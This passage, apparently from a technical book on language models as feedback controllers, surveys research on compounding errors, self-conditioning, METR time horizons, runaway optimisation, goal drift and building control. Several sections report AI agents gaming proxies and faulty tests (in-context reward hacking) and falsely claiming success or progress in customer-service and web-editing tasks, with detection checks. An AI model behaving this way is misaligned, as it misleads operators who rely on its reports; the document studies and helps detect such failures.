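If a policy makes one mistake per thousand steps and cannot recover, it spends about 4.9 steps off track on average in a run of 100 steps, and 18.8 in a run of 200. Doubling the length almost quadruples the time off track. If each mistake lasted only a single step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps. The bound describes a worst case, and a plant that drifts back to normal by itself will do much better. The bound is still a reason to distrust an open-loop test, which measures ε only in the expert's situations.

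In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed training the policy on the situations it gets itself into. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs the current policy, records the states it reaches, asks the expert for the right action in each, adds those answers to the training data and trains again. After several rounds, the data include the verge and how to get back from it. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly u·ε·T, so it grows in proportion to run length. Here ε is now measured in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In the two-state model, 1/b, the average length of an error, plays much the same role as u. In a kart-racing video game, the DAgger policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while a policy trained only on recorded laps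 did not improve when given more laps.

DAgger needs an expert to label thousands of unusual situations, and an imperfect policy must be allowed to reach those situations. In a building, an MPC controller could label situations supplied by a simulator. On a public road, a human driver has to take the wheel and show how to recover.

Training on recordings alone may be less limiting than the original bound suggests. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the performance gap between the model and the expert can grow only in proportion to T, even without corrections from the expert. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a model that can represent the expert's policy, and training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual objective for language models.

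Continuous actions make the problem harder still, because an imitator that outputs a steering angle will nearly always be off by a little, while one that picks from a list can match the expert exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie constructed control problems in which the plant is stable and the expert acts smoothly. They proved that any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on the expert's runs can have an error that grows exponentially with run length. The expert's recordings don't show how strongly it would react to a deviation it never made, so the imitator may learn the wrong gain, which can make a stable plant unstable, as in the example of the overcorrecting heater.

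The proof does not apply if the imitator uses memory, chooses at random in a way that depends on the state, or learns from demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. Later work by Thomas Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues shows that committing to a short sequence of actions at a time and adding noise while recording the expert, both common practices in robotics, can also prevent exponential error growth in some settings. None of these results provides a numerical error estimate for a particular robot. In an inherently unstable system, such as a balanced pole, even a small error can grow out of control within seconds.

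### When mistakes in the prompt cause more mistakes

A language model's mistakes can also lead to further mistakes because the harness usually puts its earlier answers back into the prompt. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate this effect. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and reports the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

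Sinha and colleagues first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. If the error rate were constant, a 50% chance of getting 15 turns right would imply an accuracy of only about 95.5% per turn, which is too low to match the nearly perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just due to earlier mistakes being carried forward.

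The decline could have come from the longer prompt alone or also from the model's earlier errors in that prompt. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the share of injected errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes once its earlier mistakes are in its input.

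Three larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but all three got worse as the history contained more errors. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text the way it began. This lets them pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but it also leads them to produce more wrong sums when the transcript is full of them.

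Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken the model's tendency to continue a pattern, because it rewards correct results. Another possible reason they give is that the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Its reasoning did not refer back to its old answers. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step still lost accuracy as errors accumulated.

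Other fixes had mixed results:

- **Checking the running total every turn.** This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
- **Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt.** This improved accuracy considerably, and a shorter window worked better. It suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs, but in a building it could delete the occupant's instructions.
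- **Taking a majority vote over several answers.** The gain was small, and well below what reasoning achieved for a similar amount of generated text.

Reasoning also lengthened the chain of additions that a model could complete in a single answer. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested failed beyond about six additions. With reasoning, and at a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. These models are from 2025, and their figures are interesting mainly because they are so far apart.

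A running sum is an artificial task with no tolerance for error, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in published records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed action for reasons unrelated to its history.

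The two-state model shows why self-conditioning would matter in a loop. Suppose the error rate rises from a to a + c·e when a share e of the recent history is wrong. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.2 as before, and an invented c of 0.1, a history made up entirely of errors would raise the error rate from 1% to 11%. The long-run share of time in error grows from 4.8% without self-conditioning to 8.4% with it, and reaches 39% if c is 0.3. The share rises sharply when c exceeds b because errors then cause new errors faster than the controller corrects old ones.

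Reasoning protects against self-conditioning but takes time, so an engineer controlling a fast plant may have to use a model that answers without reasoning. For such a model, a prompt that contains only the current state and the standing instructions seems safer, as long as the task doesn't depend on older events.

### Half-lives and METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. For the models tested, the 80% horizon on the same curve was four to six times shorter.

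The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the p^t formula in continuous time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), as in radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Ord points out that, under this assumption, an agent that has not yet failed always has the same median time left before it fails, however long it has been running.

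The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about a third of the half-life and a 99% horizon of one sixty-ninth of it. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The discrepancy is proportionally larger at 99%, where a constant hazard gives two minutes and a curve of METR's type through the two measured points gives about half a minute.

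METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. This omission matters to anyone choosing a controller, because 99% is closer to the reliability they need.

Later models have much longer 50% horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The second interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

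In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that uses a larger set of tasks. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new tasks are longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A shop agent's choice of supplier is closer to these judgement tasks than to the coding tasks.

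The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any individual model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people could more than double or halve a model's horizon. A METR note on modelling assumptions (2026) also reports that fixing one mistake in the analysis lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

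A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of one coherent piece of work by how long it would take a human, and the model may finish that work in a fraction of the time. It doesn't mean that a model can run a heating system unattended for 12 hours. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, a day of heating decisions is a very short task done 1,440 times, and the error and recovery rates describe it better than a time horizon does.

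### Does the risk of failure change during a run?

Ord has since abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. This seems to contradict self-conditioning, which makes the risk rise. A falling risk would help long runs, since a controller that had survived its first hour would be less likely to fail in its second.

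*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion. The curve pools tasks of different difficulty, and pooling alone can make a constant risk look like a falling one. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its pooled success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. Increasing task length from zero to one hour cuts its successes by 28%, but increasing it from ten hours to eleven cuts them by only 7%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks.

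METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate near 50% across such tasks is therefore a poor guide to how dependable the model is on any one of them.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. Zhao gives each task its own difficulty Z and sets the chance of success at exp(−Z·(t/s)^k), where t is the task's length and s sets the scale. The risk of failure rises during a task if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of that expression. Squaring doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. Two successes on a one-hour task are therefore as likely as one success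 on a two-hour task if k = 1, a 1.4-hour task if k = 2, or a four-hour task if k = 0.5. Comparing how the two success rates fall with task length gives an estimate of k.

Zhao applied this method to tens of thousands of METR's runs and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. In the older data set, the estimates suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer data set, they also suggested a rising risk for most of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. Even clear evidence of a rising risk (k above 1) could mean either that agents get worse as they go or that a task's difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs to do it.

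METR's data can't separate these explanations because they don't include the same task at several lengths. A controller's own log does include this, since every six-hour run contains a one-hour run and a two-hour run. An engineer can compare the errors per hundred decisions in the first hour with those in the sixth, under similar conditions. If the rates match, the formulas with constant a and b can reasonably be used to estimate longer runs. If the rate has risen, any estimate based on the first hour is too optimistic, and a test with a shortened message history would show whether self-conditioning or prompt length itself is the cause. At one error per hundred decisions and one decision a minute, an hour contains fewer than one error on average, so the comparison needs dozens of runs.

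## Recognising the failures that feedback produces

An error rate doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a controller makes. Over a long run, a language model's mistakes often follow a pattern, such as pushing one quantity higher and higher or reporting a success that never happened. Most of these patterns are visible in an ordinary log of readings and actions, so an operator who recognises them can stop a bad run early.

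### Balancing one quantity, then two

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four balancing tasks that consisted only of text and numbers. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the prompt contained the rules, the current readings, the rewards for the last action and the full history of the run. The model replied with one or two whole numbers.

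The easiest task was to keep one quantity near a target. Its level followed the rule

H(t+1) = H(t) + a(t) + Δ(t),

where a is the amount the model chose to add and Δ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. If the model did nothing, the level fell by 1 per step on average. The model could add as much as it liked but couldn't take anything away, like a heater in a room with no cooling. When the level was too high, the right action was to add nothing and wait. Levels within 10 units of the target carried no penalty, and beyond that the penalty was 10 times the distance from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

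The next task only required doing the first task twice at once, with two independent quantities, A and B, that followed the same kind of rule. Both models tended to start well and then push one quantity far past its target. The log below comes from a GPT-4o mini run in which both targets were 100.

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
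| 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | 24 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 33 |
| 26 | 0 | 20 | −4 | 284 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | 2 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

At step 10 the model added 10 units to B, which was already 10 above its target. From step 31, almost every addition to B was 5 units larger than the previous one, and B finished 10,978 units too high. Meanwhile, A stayed within 10 units of its target in every published step, so the model had not simply become incoherent.

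It was not collecting extra reward either. Adding 320 units at step 98 earned a reward of 320, while the penalty for B's level was more than 100,000. Even with no further action, B would need about 11,000 steps to return to its target if it fell by 1 unit per step, as in the first task.

In the published steps from step 8 on, the model added to A when A's last reading was below target and to B when it wasn't, which suggests that it was choosing by A's last reading. It never again waited a step without adding to either. Pihlakas and Kuriakose likewise suspect that the models had trouble waiting in this task, although the same models waited without difficulty when there was only one quantity.

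Other runs went wrong much later. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities under control for 41 steps but finished with B 227 units above its target, so it would have passed a 40-step test. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, that models usually don't recover once they flip. In the two-state model of errors and recoveries, such a flip is a rare, permanent error, which a short trial tends to miss.

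In the third task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, A and B. Each extra unit in a total was worth less than the one before, and the task penalised a gap between the totals. One Claude 3.5 Haiku run began with fairly even splits, moved through 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1, and from step 11 put all 10 units into A. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By the task's reward formula, the last 10 units earned about 0.9 in A and would have earned about 6.3 in B, even before counting the penalty. Adding a sentence recommending balance to the prompt helped, but GPT-4o mini still ended one run with that sentence at 125 and 1,105.

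The last task was to harvest a crop that regrew faster when more of it remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and slow the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini began cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units at step 34 and was still doing so at step 100, when the crop was at its maximum of 20. Under the regrowth rule, it could have taken 5 units at every step from a full crop without reducing it.

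These experiments show that such failures occur, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures by reading logs, published selected excerpts and gave no failure rates. Some runs went well throughout. Both models were small and are now old. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" and every unit added in the two target-keeping tasks earned its own small reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not test reasoning models, and they list how to do so as an open question.

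### Repeating old actions and trying too few new ones

In one of the two-quantity runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku added only 0 or 7 units in each published step, although any non-negative whole number was allowed. Such a narrow set of actions can mean that the model is copying its own history, or that it has found something that works and stopped looking for anything better. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the two tendencies separately in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Gemma2, an older family of open models from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

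The task was a room with several buttons, each of which gave a random reward around its own average. A player had to try the buttons to learn which had the highest average reward. With ten buttons and 50 steps, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten steps, then kept pressing the best button they had found so far.

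Schmied and colleagues measured copying by writing histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times, regardless of its reward. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, and the largest chose it 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random choice. The largest model still favoured the best button it had already tried, so larger models may copy much less without exploring much better.

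The largest model also often failed to act on its correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues told it to use a standard algorithm that gives rarely tried buttons a bonus, and it identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. The smallest models in the heated enclosure showed a similar mismatch between their explanations and their actions.

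Training with reinforcement learning reduced both problems in the smallest model but didn't remove them. A simpler fix was the most effective. The harness tried every button once at the start, and the 27-billion-parameter model then came close to the standard algorithm's performance. An engineer can do something similar by scheduling a few trial settings within a safe range before the model takes over. Otherwise, if 60% heater power gives acceptable results on the first day, the model may never try 40%, even if that would have been enough.

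Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that too little exploration doesn't explain the runaway runs. Unlike a greedy player in the button task, a controller that keeps adding to a quantity far above its target isn't playing it safe.

### Why runs drift

Copying, one of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider, fits their logs well. A model may continue the pattern of its recent actions instead of responding to the latest readings. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the pattern need not have begun as a mistake. The harvest cycle of 2, 3 and 4 looks like copying. So do the growing additions to B, which resumed after an interruption where they had left off, with the model adding 80 units, then nothing, then 85.

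The models may also have learned a habit of maximising, since reinforcement learning rewards higher scores, and may fall back on it when a task becomes confusing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of models in simple grid worlds, argues that exploiting a flawed reward is a structural result of optimising it with a capable model. However, the BioBlue rewards were not flawed in this way, and the models coped with a single quantity that offered the same small reward for adding. The upward direction of the runaway runs is little evidence of this habit, because the models could only add, and repeating any addition larger than the average random loss would have raised the level over time.

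The remaining explanation is that the original instruction loses influence as the history grows. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having four older models manage a simulated share portfolio. The overall goal was to cut emissions, but each model first had to pursue profit for a while and then switch back. Longer profit phases led to more drift in all four models, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little.

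Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The instruction was just as far back in the prompt, but drift was much lower in almost every case. In another version, they kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's own replies with random text. The more of these replies the history contained, the worse the agents did at returning to their goal. Both results favour copying over distance from the instruction as the explanation for drift. However, most of the correlations in the second test were not statistically significant, and the researchers call that evidence only suggestive.

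The instruction may still play some part. At the end of a run, Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goal. GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the portfolio experiment with models from 2025 and provides the closest evidence on how newer and reasoning models behave. The agent's goal was now profit, and messages from investors and staff pressed it to focus on emissions instead. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters all kept to the goal over 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini did not.

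The newer models were less robust when they took over a run that had already gone wrong. Menon and colleagues gave them a history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps and had them continue from there. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept drifting. Reasoning models resisted drift better, but only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version where the goal changed, several models bought the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. An operator who replaces a failing controller with a stronger model should therefore give it a clean history and check whether it undoes the earlier mistakes.

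Copying has the most support, but it doesn't explain where the first bad action comes from or why two independent quantities are so much harder than one. The portfolio results can't show that newer models would pass the BioBlue tasks, which require a correction at almost every step.

An engineer can test these explanations on a particular controller by replaying a failed run in a simulator from just before it went wrong. If deleting the history restores good decisions, the cause is probably copying from the history or the length of the prompt. If repeating the instruction beside the latest reading restores them, the instruction had probably stopped influencing the model's decisions. To test for a habit of maximising, the engineer can reverse the task, so that the level tends to rise and the model can only lower it. If the model then drives the level far too low, a habit of pushing quantities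 up can't be the cause.

### When the score improves and the result gets worse

In the BioBlue tasks, following the rewards would have led to good control, but most real controllers have only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants. Feedback gives the model repeated chances to exploit the difference between the proxy and the operator's goal. Suppose a shop's agent has to raise weekly sales. It cuts a price, sees sales rise in the next report and cuts again. Every report shows higher sales, while the shop makes less on each item and may end up selling at a loss.

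Alexander Pan and colleagues drew attention to this effect in 2024, calling it in-context reward hacking. It happens during use, as the model revises its behaviour in response to feedback in the prompt, whereas ordinary reward hacking happens in training and changes the model's weights. In the best-known example, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also mentions, an agent's social media posts become more toxic as it tries to increase engagement.

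Failures can also come from the model or tests used to evaluate the work. In 2024 essay-writing experiments by Jane Pan and colleagues, a language model's scores for the essays rose over successive revisions while their actual quality stalled or declined. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models feedback from faulty tests and found considerable in-context reward hacking, even in the latest models it tried. These models could change their own code but not the tests, so removing access to the scoring system does not fully prevent reward hacking.

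When feedback causes a failure, the log shows the measure in the agent's prompt improving while something outside the prompt gets worse. A shop owner who records only sales will not notice that profit is falling. The owner should also record at least one other measure, such as profit or returned goods, and keep it out of the agent's prompt so that the agent can't adjust its behaviour to it.

### Reports of success that never happened

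An agent may also report a result that doesn't exist. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success, which is 6% of all runs. In typical cases, an airline agent announced a refund that was missing from the database, and a shop agent confirmed a return that had never been recorded. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about one such claim in fourteen would be false.

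The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks on whether it had. The setting also seemed to matter. False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani warns that telecom is the only such setting in the data and may differ in other ways.

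Having another language model read the transcript doesn't solve the problem. Advani tried five models as judges, with several prompts, and scored them by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and the best one reached 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification didn't raise that top score.

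A simple classifier based on word counts scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If an operator reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. About half of those reviews would be false alarms. The classifier did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on shop conversations, or the reverse, so each new use needs its own labelled examples.

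The sequence of tool calls can also help identify false successes. On AppWorld, a test in which older coding agents handled email, payments and shopping, false successes typically contained many calls that read data, followed by a declaration that the task was complete. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to write, such as placing the same order two or three times. An agent's claim to have changed something is very doubtful if the log contains no call that could have changed it. Even a write call shows only that the agent tried, so checking the database is still more reliable.

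Robot agents make similar mistakes. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared models' reports of what they had done with the state of a simulated world and found that the models sometimes reported success after failing.

False reports of success do more damage in a loop, because the agent bases its next action on them. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a sign-up page over six cycles per run, while a separate program that the agent could not see simulated visitors and counted sign-ups. In the main comparison, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the edit left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them.

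In one run, the agent's first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, then 95, then 104. These edits removed unnecessary steps and made the page clearer. The agent then added customer praise, an email box and a named testimonial, which all sound like sensible marketing, but sign-ups fell to 91. The agent recorded all six edits as improvements.

Park and Choi kept the agent the same and varied what decided whether an edit stayed. Sign-ups started at 33.3 on average.

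| What approved the edits | Harmful edits accepted | Helpful edits accepted | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| The measured change in sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The last row's acceptance rates follow from the rule, which accepts an edit only if sign-ups rise. The stronger model's errors are more informative, because it had every file and a prompt that told it to be critical, but nothing in the files showed how visitors would react. On a second task, where the files showed whether the page met a list of requirements, the same model made no errors. A language model can therefore be a good judge of work it can inspect completely, but not of effects outside that work.

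This was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement, so the differences in final sign-ups are uncertain. The simulator was also a proxy, and it counted removing an email verification step as an improvement because more visitors signed up, although a real company might have gained mostly fake accounts. Measuring the outside world prevents false claims of progress, but the operator still has to choose the right thing to measure.

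### Symptoms and checks

Many useful checks take only a few lines of ordinary code. For example, an alarm could go off whenever the model adds to a quantity that is already more than 10 units above its target. In the GPT-4o mini run logged above, this alarm would have gone off at step 12, when B was 25 units too high. B later rose to nearly 11,000 units above its target.

| Symptom | What the log shows | Check to run |
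|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Readings swing around the target, or actions repeat in a cycle while the readings are steady | Make smaller corrections and see whether the swings shrink, which points to excessive gain or delay. If only the actions cycle, ask again with the history removed |
| Saturation | An action stays at its limit or keeps growing | Raise an alarm when the action moves a quantity further from its target. Full heat is fine in a cold room but not in a warm one |
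| One neglected objective | One error grows while the others, or the average, look normal | Set a separate alarm limit for each objective |
| Unchanging actions | The same one or two actions appear whatever the readings are | Put a very different reading into a copy of the prompt and see whether the action changes |
| Unsupported reasons | The explanation cites data that no sensor or tool returned, as in the greenhouse | Match each cited fact to a logged reading or tool result, and block the action if there is no match |
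| False success or progress | The agent reports a change, but there is no write call or no effect outside the transcript | Read the database, sensor or sales record directly, through a channel the agent can't alter |
| Better score, worse result | The target measure improves while costs, complaints or returns rise | Track at least one important measure that the agent doesn't see |

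## Comparing the model with a conventional controller

Engineers can tell from a log that a controller is failing, but not whether another controller would have done better on the same plant. Buildings are a good place to test this because engineers already have good controllers for them, and a language model has time to set the equipment directly. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) note in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that room temperature and CO2 change slowly enough to leave several minutes for computation between actions.

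A fair comparison gives every controller the same measurements, limits and disturbances. It also reports energy use, temperature and air quality separately, because any controller can save energy by heating, cooling or ventilating too little.

The conventional controller should be one that a competent engineer would install. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe the usual practice as holding 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, and they cite savings of 30 to 50% from thermostats that respond to occupancy and adapt the set point to the weather. A language model that saves 30% compared with a fixed set point may therefore be no better than a good thermostat.

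### Four office zones and seven actuators

*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) met most of these conditions in a simulated Tokyo office. One central unit mixes outdoor air with air returning from four zones, cools the mixture and blows it back to them. The controller sets seven actuators: a damper for each zone, a damper for outdoor air, a chilled-water valve and the fan speed. The actuators' effects interact. Sending more air to a warm zone leaves less for the others, and outdoor air dilutes the CO2 people exhale but brings in heat and moisture in summer.

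The simulator replayed the weather of the five weekdays from 28 July to 1 August 2025 and used the same occupancy schedule for every controller. Each controller had to use as little electricity as possible between 8:00 and 18:00 while keeping every zone between 25 and 27 °C and its CO2 at or below 1,000 parts per million (ppm). It acted every five minutes, so a run had 600 decisions during working hours.

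Shioda and colleagues compared three main controllers:

- **A rule-based baseline**, adapted from Guideline 36, a published standard for efficient building control. PI loops (PID without the derivative term) adjust the dampers. Higher-level rules reduce duct pressure and cooling until some zone needs more.
- **A reinforcement-learning controller**, a neural network that practised for 10,000 episodes in the same emulator, using weather from July 2024.
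- **GPT-5**, in its August 2025 version, with a written description of the equipment and no training on the building.

The last two both received the temperature and CO2 level in each zone, the latest changes in these, the outdoor temperature, the time and the previous action. The baseline also used a supply air temperature sensor.

| | Rule-based baseline | Reinforcement learning | GPT-5, first run |
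|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 417.2 kWh | 398.6 kWh (−4.5%) | 388.2 kWh (−6.9%) |
| Outdoor air | 69,378 kg | 73,472 kg | 63,963 kg |
| Time within 25–27 °C | 90.1% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Time at or below 1,000 ppm CO2 | 97.3% | 99.98% | 95.0% |
| Total CO2 excess | 124.8 ppm-hours | 0.2 ppm-hours | 52.8 ppm-hours |
| Highest CO2 | 1,083 ppm | 1,007 ppm | 1,033 ppm |

In three runs under identical conditions, GPT-5 used 6.8 to 7.4% less electricity than the baseline and kept CO2 at or below the limit 92.7 to 95.0% of the time. The three electricity totals were within 0.6% of each other, even though the fan used from 35 to 47 kWh and the pump from 23 to 36 kWh.

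GPT-5 took 45 seconds to respond on average and 94 seconds at most, and a five-day run cost about $22. The emulator advanced only after each answer, so the scores do not include the effect of acting on measurements that are 45 seconds old. With five minutes between decisions, that effect would probably be small.

### Electricity savings and air quality

The reinforcement-learning controller still seems the better choice for this office, although it used 2.7% more electricity than GPT-5. It almost never exceeded the CO2 limit and brought in 6% more outdoor air than the baseline, while GPT-5 brought in about 8% less than the baseline. Cooling less outdoor air saves electricity, but Shioda and colleagues did not measure how much of GPT-5's saving came from this.

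GPT-5 and the baseline also rank differently on the two CO2 measures. Across the four zones, CO2 was over the limit for a total of about 10 hours under GPT-5 and about 5.4 hours under the baseline. But the average excess was only about 5 ppm under GPT-5, compared with 23 ppm under the baseline, so GPT-5's total excess was less than half as large. Reporting only one of the two measures would therefore be misleading.

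The last day, which was cooler and more humid, accounted for 63% of the baseline's five-day CO2 excess. That day, the baseline let one zone cool to 23.2 °C and CO2 rise to 1,083 ppm. Over the other four days, the baseline's total CO2 excess was slightly smaller than GPT-5's (45.6 against 52.3 ppm-hours), and GPT-5 used 6.3% less electricity. Shioda and colleagues suggest that the baseline's settings may need reassessment for cooler, more humid conditions, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two controllers.

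The controllers also had different CO2 targets and limits. The baseline had a set point of 950 ppm to leave a margin. The reinforcement-learning controller's penalty was centred on 1,000 ppm, with an extra penalty above 1,100 ppm. GPT-5's prompt gave 1,000 ppm as the target and 1,050 ppm as a limit it must never exceed. The researchers had added the limit because GPT-5 kept CO2 near 900 ppm in preliminary runs that specified only the target. In the main runs with GPT-5, CO2 never exceeded 1,033 ppm. GPT-5's lower compliance may therefore partly reflect the prompt, and a stricter prompt would probably have reduced the electricity saving.

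An engineer could remove this ambiguity by running each controller at several CO2 settings, plotting electricity use against CO2 compliance, and comparing the controllers at equal air quality. For example, if the baseline used 3% less electricity when allowed the same CO2 levels as GPT-5, only the rest of GPT-5's saving would be due to better control.

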